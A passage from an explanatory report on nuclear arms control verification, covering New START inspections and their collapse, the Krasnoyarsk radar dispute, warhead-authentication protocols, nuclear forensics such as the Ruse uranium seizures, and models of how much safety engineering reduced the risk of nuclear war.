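If the country has cheated on 20% of its missiles, the chance rises to 89%. Inspections were particularly weak for mobile missiles. Morić and Korda report that the host had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, and that Russia often had time to drive launchers away.

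Some American critics thought New START gave up too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which favours a larger nuclear force, complained that the treaty dropped portal monitoring, the ban on encryption and the limits on mobile missiles in storage. Instead of hosting inspectors at Votkinsk, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that satellites could look for it. The two countries shared telemetry from no more than five tests a year.

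The United States would know less about new Russian missiles under New START, as the critics said, but the treaty limited deployed warheads and provided for a direct count of them, instead of START's rule of thumb. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification. START scored 58.7 out of 100 and New START 56.8, the two highest scores. The exact numbers depend on the weights they chose, but the scores are close enough to suggest that New START was not the collapse in standards that its critics described.

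### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inland might help guide defensive missiles. This radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across a long stretch of Soviet territory.

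Everyone agreed that the radar existed, but its purpose was disputed. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The building closely resembled known early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for watching satellites, so the American case was strong, but the radar's purpose was still an inference. President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. In September 1987 Soviet officials let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished building, but the argument continued.

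Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction of the radar the next month. The United States insisted it would not sign a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down, and in September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation of the treaty. Satellites had found the radar six years earlier, but the Soviet Union conceded only once its leaders became more interested in better relations with Washington. The delay did little military harm, because the radar never went into operation.

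In a later dispute, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, and Russia denied the charge. Detecting the missile did not save the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating, though a violation that nobody ever discovered would not appear in such a record.

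### Confirming that an object is a warhead

New START inspectors did not have to confirm that a re-entry vehicle contained a warhead, because a country that put an empty one on a missile used up part of its own quota. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would give them a reason to hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead without learning how it was built.

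A warhead's radiation is fairly easy to detect. In July 1989 American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had put seismometers in Kazakhstan, measured a Soviet warhead on a cruise missile aboard a ship off Yalta. Their gamma-ray detector identified uranium and plutonium within minutes. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector could pick up the warhead from tens of metres away. But a detailed gamma-ray spectrum can reveal what the bomb is made of and how its materials are arranged, so a government would not routinely let a rival record one.

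An information barrier puts the detector and its computer inside a sealed box that shows only a green or red light. The box might check that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that there is more than an agreed amount of it. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists used such a system to measure a real plutonium weapon component in front of a Russian delegation, which saw only whether the component passed each test.

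The host has to be sure that the box that measures the warhead leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host can't make it show a green light at will. Whoever builds the box could rig it, so the two sides can build several identical boxes together and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart. But neither side will let the other take home a box that has measured a real warhead. Such simple tests also can't prove that an object is a bomb, since a lump of plutonium of the right mass would pass.

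Another method compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors have picked from a deployed missile. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed doing this by adapting a zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Neutrons pass through the object and leave bubbles in detectors on the far side, which would normally form a picture of the interior. To hide that picture, the host secretly loads the detectors with its negative before the measurement. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. The host loads the first with 700 counts and the second with 300, so after the measurement both read about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector reads about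 1,200. Random variation at 1,000 counts is only about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the inspector can easily detect the extra 200.

The host could still cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the genuine warhead and another to suit the fake. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. A cheating host then has a 1 in 2 chance of going undetected each time, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so ten times in a row.

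In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues at Princeton tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The detectors showed when two arrangements differed, and showed only noise when they matched. Two years later a group at MIT demonstrated a different system, which uses gamma rays to identify particular isotopes and masks the measurement with a foil whose composition the host keeps secret. It detected a mock warhead in which the researchers had replaced uranium with lead. No published test of either method has used a real weapon, and no treaty uses either method. Researchers have shown that the physics can work, but not that a suspicious government would trust the equipment around its warheads.

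It's easier to confirm that a place contains no nuclear weapons, because inspectors don't need to examine any secret design. Morić and Korda suggest starting with visits to storage sites that a country has declared empty.

### The inspections stop

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, Russia announced that it was suspending inspections because American sanctions had restricted its inspectors' travel. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. Both countries continued to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

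Putin said Russia would stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer be sure. In three consecutive annual reports, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was below the warhead limit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. In January 2025 the department said that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this assessment came from national technical means alone. So four years after the last inspection, American intelligence could still estimate deployed warheads fairly closely, but not closely enough to tell whether Russia was over the limit.

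The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called that "a good idea", but the United States never accepted. After the treaty expired, Russia said it would keep to the limits if the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the official who later presented the Lop Nor evidence, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep to them, according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*.

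Each side can still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence. But the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) expected confidence about deployed warheads to fade without inspections and notifications. This is a serious gap because each side could add warheads faster than missiles, launchers or bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, although this would take considerable time and money. It could also add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and load bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Most of this would not require new silos or submarines that satellites could count.

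The formal promise not to interfere with satellites expired with New START, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. The United States and Russia now rely more heavily on their satellites and have less legal protection for them.

### Satellites without inspectors

In November 2025, Morić and Korda proposed that countries use satellites to do the work of inspectors and help each other get the images they need. They call this "cooperative technical means". The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as the satellite passed overhead. Bombers and mobile launchers would have codes painted on them. To show how many warheads a missile carried, the host would remove its nose cone and leave the re-entry vehicles in view.

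Better satellites make this more plausible. The sharpest commercial images have traditionally shown details down to about 30 centimetres. In 2019 Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out from it that American spy satellites could see details of 10 centimetres or less. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and can detect changes in the ground between two passes. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads to warhead stores with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that a radar satellite would detect if a truck had driven past.

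Sandia estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than that to catch it. When a host exposes a missile's re-entry vehicles, a satellite would also have to pass soon after the inspector chooses the missile, before anyone could remove some of them. New START inspectors were on site and could watch the front section the whole time.

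Morić and Korda admit that satellites can't distinguish a warhead from a decoy and would probably miss the movement of a few weapons. They also don't know whether commercial images can reliably show if an open silo contains a missile. They argue that cheating on a scale that mattered would need so many vehicles, crews and hidden buildings that somebody would notice. This is convincing for silos, since amateur and academic analysts found hundreds of new ones in China in 2021. The argument is weaker for warheads already stored beside missiles that have room for them.

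Other critics object to trusting Russia at all. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, argues that Russia had violated New START for years and that Putin's offer to extend the limits included no verification. Morić and Korda's proposal does include verification, but it would need Russia to open silos on request, and since 2023 Russia has refused even to send routine notifications. Morić and Korda think their plan would be easier to accept because no foreigner would enter a base. That would remove one objection, but Moscow's stated reason for suspending New START was the war in Ukraine.

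The presidents of Russia, the United States and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Before the meeting, President Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

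## Nuclear forensics: tracing material or a bomb to its source

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory analysis of nuclear material or bomb debris to learn how, when and where the material or bomb was made. Investigators need it when police seize smuggled uranium, and would need it if a bomb exploded and nobody claimed it. Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible, based on both forensics and intelligence. Experts once used the two terms interchangeably, according to Kristo's *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics*. The distinction is useful because a laboratory may trace uranium to a factory without learning whether the government gave it away or a worker stole it.

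### The filter papers of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. On 3 September, filter papers on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up more radioactivity than usual. The Air Force sent more aircraft to sample the same air mass, and chemists at Tracerlab, a contractor, separated the elements on the filters.

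The chemists found barium, cerium, molybdenum and other fission products in the debris. Some officials suspected a reactor accident, but the chemists could rule that out by dating the debris. Fission produces isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 one of about 12.8 days, so the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 halves roughly every three and a half days. A reactor makes fission products over months, so different pairs of isotopes would give different dates. The dates from the debris agreed, as they would after an explosion.

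A panel of scientists chaired by Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, concluded that a bomb had exploded in Asia between 26 and 29 August. They thought its composition resembled that of the plutonium bomb the United States had tested in New Mexico in 1945. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

Attribution was easy in this case because no other country in Asia could have built a bomb. *Nuclear Forensics* (2008), a report by the American Physical Society and AAAS, points out that Cold War analysts generally knew whose test they were studying and wanted to learn about the weapon. After a terrorist attack, investigators would have to compare the debris with material from every plausible source, so they would need samples or data from many countries.

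### What a sample can show

Seized material is easier to study than debris because it keeps its original chemical and physical form. The quantities are usually small, so investigators can take their time. After an explosion, the remains of the bomb condense from a very hot gas onto dust and melted rock. Analysts need only about a billionth of the fission products, a few hundred nanograms. But because some elements condense sooner than others, analysts have to collect samples in several places. The American Physical Society and AAAS estimated that confirming a nuclear explosion would take an hour or less, and telling whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium would take hours to days. Working out the design, or the age and history of the material, could take months.

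Isotopes are the most informative clue. Uranium-236 is practically absent from natural uranium but forms in reactors, so a sample with much of it contains uranium from used fuel. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it.

Impurities can show how someone processed the material. Iron and chromium may come from steel tools, and traces of a solvent called tributyl phosphate suggest that a plant extracted the material from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). The dimensions of a fuel pellet are often unique to one type of reactor, and the grain size of a powder depends on the manufacturing process. Ordinary police evidence such as pollen, fibres and hair can be just as useful. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007) describes searching radioactive samples for these traces, which might show where a package has been and who handled it.

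A sample's age is the time since someone last purified it. Purification removes the products of radioactive decay, which then build up again at a known rate. Plutonium-241 decays to americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If the plutonium contained no americium at the start, and *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is

*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *R*).

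A ratio of 0.5 means one americium atom for every two of plutonium. Two thirds of the original plutonium-241 is left, and the age is

14.3 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 8.4 years.

Americium-241 decays too, but its half-life is more than 400 years, so this hardly affects the result.

The calculated age is too high if the purification was incomplete. If it left one americium atom for every ten of plutonium-241, a measured ratio of 0.5 would mean an age of only about 6.4 years. Analysts can catch this error by dating the sample again with other isotopes, such as plutonium-239 and the uranium-235 it decays into. In American weapons-grade plutonium, the americium method often gives a higher age than the uranium methods, apparently because the plants removed uranium more thoroughly than americium.

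Uranium is harder to date because its isotopes decay slowly. In ten years only about 28 in every million atoms of uranium-234 turn into thorium-230, so the laboratory has to measure tiny amounts of thorium.

### Three ampoules of the same powder

On 29 May 1999 a Bulgarian border guard at Ruse, on the Danube, became suspicious of a driver returning from Turkey and searched the car. The guard found a receipt for uranium-235, written in Cyrillic, and a lead container hidden inside an air compressor in the boot. The container held a sealed glass ampoule, encased in yellow wax, with about four grams of fine black powder. The driver said the material came from Moldova and that an attempt to sell it in Turkey had failed.

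Bulgaria sent the powder to the United States, where Livermore led the analysis. The powder was uranium oxide enriched to about 73% uranium-235. Smith's *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution* reports that it also contained 12% uranium-236, traces of plutonium and leftover fission products, which meant a plant had recovered the uranium from used reactor fuel. The wax contained a pigment rarely used in North America, the wood fibres in the paper label were not from North American species, and the lead did not match American ores.

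Police seized similar ampoules in Paris in 2001 and in Chisinau in 2011. The measurements below come mainly from Smith (2021), in *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination*.

| Seizure | Amount | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 | Estimated date of last purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruse, 1999 | 4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | October 1993, ± 50 days |
| Paris, 2001 | 0.47 g | 72.6% | 12.2% | November 1994, ± 100 days |
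| Chisinau, 2011 | 4.4 g | 72.7% | 12.1% | December 1992, ± 1 year |

All three ampoules came in lead containers with the same sort of yellow wax. Their isotopes match so closely that a shared origin is very likely. But the dates for the Ruse and Paris samples are 13 months apart, well outside the margins of error, so those two were probably different batches from the same plant.

American officials told the Center for Public Integrity (2015) that the evidence pointed to Mayak, a closed nuclear complex in the Urals. Between 2004 and 2006, Livermore paid Russia's Bochvar Institute to analyse about half a gram of the Ruse powder. The Russian scientists confirmed the American measurements and agreed that the uranium came from reprocessed fuel, but they thought any nuclear state with the right plants could have made it. Smith, a Livermore scientist, wrote in 2021 that the evidence on the exact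 source was still inconclusive, although analysts could rule out North America.

Even if Mayak was the source, nobody has publicly identified the thief or whoever was supplying the samples. The sellers presented each ampoule as a sample of a larger stock, said to be 30 kilograms in the Paris case. By 2015 courts had dealt with seven people, whom officials described as low-level members of the network. Moldovan police asked Russia several times about a former Russian colonel they considered the ringleader and got no answer. The man caught at Ruse was convicted only of a customs offence, because Bulgaria had no law against possessing nuclear material.

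Georgia also seized uranium in 2003, 2006 and 2010, and the Center for Public Integrity lists the uranium in all three cases as enriched to 89%. The material could have a common source, but matching enrichment alone is much weaker evidence than the match between the three ampoules in both isotopes, the form of the powder and the packaging.

### Would a state expect to be caught?

Governments pay for nuclear forensics partly because they hope it will deter an attack. The argument has four premises:

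1. Terrorists can't produce fissile material themselves, so they have to get it, or a finished bomb, from a state.
2. If they exploded a bomb, investigators would discover which state had supplied it.
3. The victim would punish that state severely.
4. The state's leaders know this and want to survive.

If all four are true, no government will give terrorists a bomb. The best-known defence of this conclusion is by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. No terrorist has used a nuclear weapon, so they looked at how often investigators had identified the groups behind conventional attacks. Their data cover more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

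Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that only 40 to 45% of all terrorist attacks were traced to the group responsible. The share rose with the number of deaths, reaching 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press think that once the group was known, finding its sponsor would be simple. Few terrorist groups have more than one sponsor, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

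The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts cases in which investigators identified a group rather than a government. Many terrorist groups also want credit for their attacks, whereas a government hoping to stay hidden would look for one that didn't. Lieber and Press answer that no government would trust its survival to strangers, so it would choose a long-standing partner, and investigators would look there first. The list of suspects has grown since they wrote, because the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017.

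Still, the deterrent doesn't require a rate as high as 97%, because a government that expected even a 50% chance of being destroyed would need an extraordinary reason to go ahead.

### Slow results and missing samples

A sponsor would gain little from slow forensics, since punishment two months after an attack is almost as bad as punishment after two days. The delay is more dangerous for innocent countries, because the public would demand an answer within days. The American Physical Society and AAAS warned that this pressure could lead to "mistaken or opportunistic identification" of the source. Laboratory work could help by showing that the debris did not match the suspected country's material.

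Tracing debris to its source requires something to compare it with. The same working group simulated weapons-grade plutonium from several kinds of reactor. It could easily distinguish plutonium made in breeder reactors or ordinary power reactors from plutonium made in reactors fuelled with natural uranium. But plutonium from the reactor type used by the United States, Russia and China was virtually identical to plutonium from a type used by India and Pakistan. An analyst with only calculations might therefore be unable to tell which of the five countries made the material. Real samples would probably differ in small ways that the simulations omit, but governments rarely share them. Kristo reports that Russia treats the isotopic composition of its highly enriched uranium as a state secret, while the United States does not classify its own.

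American laboratories also have a classified collection of foreign material, gathered partly through intelligence. Outsiders, including potential sponsors, can't tell how complete it is, which may help deterrence.

### Who would believe it, and what would follow

Other governments might not accept an American accusation, especially after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The disagreement over the Ruse powder shows how this could happen even when both sides accept the measurements. The American Physical Society and AAAS suggested that outside experts, perhaps including foreigners, should review the findings before a president announced them. Public proof would matter for winning allies and for the legitimacy of a reprisal, but less for deterrence, because a sponsor has to worry about what the US government believes even if no one else agrees.

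Lieber and Press take severe retaliation almost for granted. Leah cites the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq in support, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea do, and attacking either could lead to the destruction of another city in the United States or an allied country. A sponsor might hope that this risk would restrain Washington, but counting on it would be reckless.

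A leader might also not care about surviving. Lieber and Press reply in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that such a leader would attack directly. This is less convincing for a government that has a bomb but no missile able to reach its enemy, because smuggling may be its only way to deliver the bomb.

The terrorists themselves may be impossible to deter by threats of punishment. In a separate study of weapons of mass destruction, the National Academies note that some groups, including Islamic State, want retaliation because they hope to start a wider war.

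The argument is weakest when nobody in government chose to supply the material. In 1994 a machinist at the Elektrostal fuel plant near Moscow told police he had walked out with three kilograms of weapons-grade uranium hidden in protective gloves. He gave it to a relative, a butcher in St Petersburg, who kept it in a jar in the refrigerator while looking for a buyer. Threatening the Russian government would not have stopped them, except perhaps by making the government guard the plant better.

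The United States could threaten to punish states for negligence, but it is hard to believe that it would attack Russia over a theft. The threat might also backfire, because a government that expects punishment for losing uranium has a reason to hide the loss when other countries most need to know what is missing.

A government is unlikely to hand over a bomb deliberately, but forensics is only a small part of the reason. Lieber and Press credit phone intercepts, informers and tips from allies for most successful attribution. They complain that officials who lament the gaps in American forensics encourage enemies to think they could get away with an attack. But those officials would find it hard to ask Congress for money to fix the gaps without acknowledging them.

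Forensics is arguably more useful before an attack. If analysts can trace a seized sample to a particular plant, the plant's owner can investigate how the material got out and stop the next theft. This depends on the owner's cooperation, which Russia did not give in the case of the three ampoules.

### Keeping enough chemists

In 2008 a working group of the American Physical Society and AAAS counted about 35 to 50 scientists working on nuclear forensics in the American national laboratories, at least ten too few for routine work. An emergency would need two or three times as many as the laboratories had. Between a third and a half of the current scientists were likely to retire within 10 to 15 years, and universities were closing the radiochemistry programmes that might have trained replacements. The working group wanted the laboratories to hire three or four new PhDs a year for a decade.

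Two years later, the National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) found that American laboratories had shown their skill in real seizures and in exercises, but that the capability would decline without better leadership and more money. The Department of Homeland Security paid for graduate fellowships that produced many new specialists, but in 2015 it decided that it had met its target and stopped recruiting students. The National Academies' *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics* (2021) called this decision surprising because experienced staff continue to retire.

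The 2021 committee found that techniques and response times had improved, but that most of the programme was short of money, although funding had grown until 2016. Several agencies would pay for individual analyses but not for the buildings, equipment and staff that the laboratories needed between cases. An official had told the 2010 committee that "the first glass is pretty expensive if you have to build the winery". In January 2021 a presidential memorandum moved much of the responsibility to the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency. The committee welcomed this and urged the NNSA to restart the fellowships. It said the programme should be larger, but did not say how many people it needed.

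Analysts can now work with much smaller samples. European scientists dated the Chisinau uranium from a swipe containing only nanograms of it. Laboratories can also examine individual particles, which may differ greatly from the sample's average. In one batch of contaminated scrap metal in Europe, bulk measurements found uranium enriched to at most 28%, but some particles reached 94%, which is weapons-grade. In 2026, physicists in Kyiv reported that they could estimate the amount of uranium-238 in seized reactor fuel from the neutrons the isotope emits, with an uncertainty below 2%.

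After an explosion, the main need is still to get good samples quickly. The National Academies recommended more work on drones that could collect fallout without exposing people to radiation, and on instruments that could take early measurements at the scene.

International sharing has gone furthest with uranium ore and other material that can't be used directly in a bomb. Livermore signed agreements for samples with Kazakhstan and Tajikistan in 2006, and Kristo reports that trace elements can distinguish some Central Asian sources from one another. *Joint Sample Analysis of Nuclear Forensic Materials Provided by Kazakhstan* (Tompson, Kips and colleagues, 2023) describes how American and Kazakh scientists have since analysed samples together. Australia's nuclear research organisation has also helped a smaller programme by training Philippine scientists who later handled a real case, according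 to ANSTO's *Sharing forensic expertise benefits real world event in the Philippines*.

Russian samples would be much more valuable. An NNSA official told the Senate in 2015 that the bomb-usable material in all of the roughly 20 documented seizures since 1992 had come from the former Soviet Union. In its budget request that year, the NNSA moved all its spending on nuclear security in Russia to other purposes.

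## How much of the fall in nuclear risk came from engineering

The counterfactual contribution of a safety measure is the difference between the actual risk and what the risk would have been without it. For the locks on American warheads, this means comparing the real Cold War with one in which Kennedy never ordered them. Nobody can observe that second history, and the real one provides only a single result, the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

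The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had a 92% chance of avoiding it for the 81 years since Hiroshima. At 1% a year, it would still have had a 44% chance. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% would be an enormous achievement, but we could not tell from the absence of war alone whether a measure had done so.

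*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives further reasons not to infer the risk of nuclear war from the historical record. World War II, the only nuclear war so far, began before nuclear weapons existed and ended with only one country having them, so it is a poor guide to wars between nuclear powers. The risk also changes from year to year with wars and crises. Finally, the absence of a large nuclear war is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the people who now study the risk would not be alive if one had happened.

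Near misses might help us estimate how much engineering reduced nuclear risk, but historians disagree about how close they came to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In another, Arkhipov only helped to calm the commander, who was never close to firing.

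### What 32 accidents can prove

Accidents with warheads are more common than near-wars, so they ought to give better statistics. The official American list, which The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints with critical comments, contains 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with any nuclear yield. If each accident had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of 32 in a row without one would be (1 − *p*)^32. Setting this equal to 5% gives

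*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 9%.

The accident record rules out, with 95% confidence, a chance of a nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. The design goal is one in a million, about 90,000 times lower. Confirming that goal from the record with the same confidence would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

The 9% limit is too low. According to their descriptions, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the fissile core was absent or in a separate container, or because only parts of weapons were present. Counting only the other 16 accidents raises the limit to 17%.

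The Pentagon has also changed its list of accidents. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) found that the list had 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 by 1980, and that it still omits four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a much wider count from a 1970s study, which found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. If every case had been a fair test, the limit would fall to 0.25%. That is still 2,500 times the goal, and many of the incidents were probably too mild to test anything.

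None of the 32 accidents involved a warhead with modern strong and weak links, so it was older designs, including the switches that Sandia's engineers were trying to replace, that went through those accidents without a nuclear detonation.

Thirty-one of the accidents happened by the spring of 1968, or about 1.6 a year, and only one happened in the next twelve years. The annual number of accidents, and the risk with it, fell about twentyfold before the modern devices could have made much difference. The main reason was probably the end of airborne alert in 1968. The Pentagon attributed that decision to the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could take over some of the bombers' work. Engineers had built those missiles, but not as a safety measure.

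### An example with four routes

Suppose the yearly risk of a nuclear explosion is 0.5% from deliberate escalation, 0.3% from false alarms, 0.1% from accidents and 0.1% from unauthorized use, or 1.0% in all. Engineers then remove 90% of the last two risks. The new total is

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.82%.

The devices have worked very well, but the total risk has fallen by only 18%. If engineers also halve the risk from false alarms, the total falls to 0.67%.

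The result depends heavily on the starting mix, which nobody knows. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance of various kinds of nuclear explosion by 2030. Their "accidental" category covers any explosion that leaders did not order, including unauthorized use. The table applies the same 90% cut to their median answers and to two invented mixes.

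| Starting mix | Deliberate | False alarm | Accident or unauthorized use | Total | Total after the cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, per year | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.82% | 18% |
| Mostly accidents, per year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.46% | 54% |
| Experts, by 2030 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.65% | 0.605% | 7% |

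(Adding medians is crude, but the difference between the two groups is too large for this to matter much.)

The survey answers also describe the present, when most of the devices are already in place. This changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose the risks in the first row are what remains after engineers have already removed 90% of the accidents and unauthorized use. Without the devices, those two risks would have been 1% each, and the total would have been

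0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.8%.

Engineering would then have cut the risk by 64% instead of 18%. Accidents may be a small part of today's risk because safety devices worked, so the small share of accidents doesn't show that the devices never mattered much.

The example also counts every explosion equally. The median respondent in both of Williams's groups thought that an accidental explosion would not change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, meaning at least 10 million deaths. Around 15% would lower their forecast, reasoning that the shock might frighten governments into reducing the danger. If only one in ten accidental or unauthorized explosions led to a war, the devices in the first row would cut the risk of war by about 2%, though they would still have prevented explosions that might each have destroyed a city.

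### Published estimates

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model of a war between the United States and Russia caused by a false alarm. They multiplied the number of alarms per year by the chance that an alarm reaches the national leader and the chance that the leader then launches. They did this separately for calm periods and crises, and added a small risk that one country mistakes a terrorist's nuclear bomb for an attack by the other. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they picked each one at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

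The model's median estimate of the risk was 0.9% a year, and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0.02% to 7%. At 7% a year, the two countries would have had about a 7% chance of getting through the 37 years the model covers. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% a year.

The alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, and the model assumes that Russian systems work like American ones. The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, since none ever has. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which no leader launched. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one alarm that had led a president to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so their average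 estimate is one in three, which reflects the lack of data more than any evidence of how presidents behave.

The same method makes repairs to warning systems look less useful than they are. If engineers prevent half of the false alarms, there are fewer past alarms that officers handled safely, so the formula assigns a higher chance of escalation to each remaining alarm. The model's estimate of the risk therefore falls by less than half. Repairing a circuit doesn't itself make officers more likely to believe a false alarm, although a leader may trust a system more if its false alarms are rare.

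Baum and colleagues cover much more ground, with 14 ways a nuclear war could start and 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They deliberately give no probability, because they think any figure would require too much guesswork. They do explain an earlier model by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, for a war that grows out of something like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one that did. He then guessed that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The lowest and highest results are

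0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year

and

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year.

The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses. Hellman later preferred a simpler method for a first estimate and reserved detailed models for finding ways to reduce the risk.

That is a sensible use for these models, because multiplying the steps shows that halving any one of them halves the result, whatever the true numbers are. But the models can't show how much the devices in warheads reduced the risk. Hellman's has no separate term for a lock or a strong link, and Barrett's covers only launches that leaders order by mistake. Baum's includes accidental and unauthorized explosions but gives no numbers for them. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) asks how anyone can know how much national policies change the likelihood of nuclear war, or whether they raise or lower it, and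 so far nobody has a good answer.

### Who deserves the credit

Many weapon engineers believe their work entirely eliminated some of the ways a disaster could happen. They point out that a strong link protects a warhead regardless of the president's character or how well the crew performs that day. The best evidence comes from the accidents at Palomares and Thule, where the high explosive detonated but the cores produced no nuclear yield. Goldsboro is a more dramatic case, because without the last switch there would probably have been a nuclear explosion. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara as saying that the country had avoided one "by the slightest margin of chance".

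The best objection to the case for engineering is that engineers reduced the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion without eliminating it, and that operational decisions reduced it too. Only half the stockpile had the modern safety system in 1990, more than two decades after bombers stopped flying around the clock with nuclear weapons. The Goldsboro accident also complicates the case for engineering. A switch prevented the explosion, but the bomb was over North Carolina because of a policy based on the assumption that such switches were good enough.

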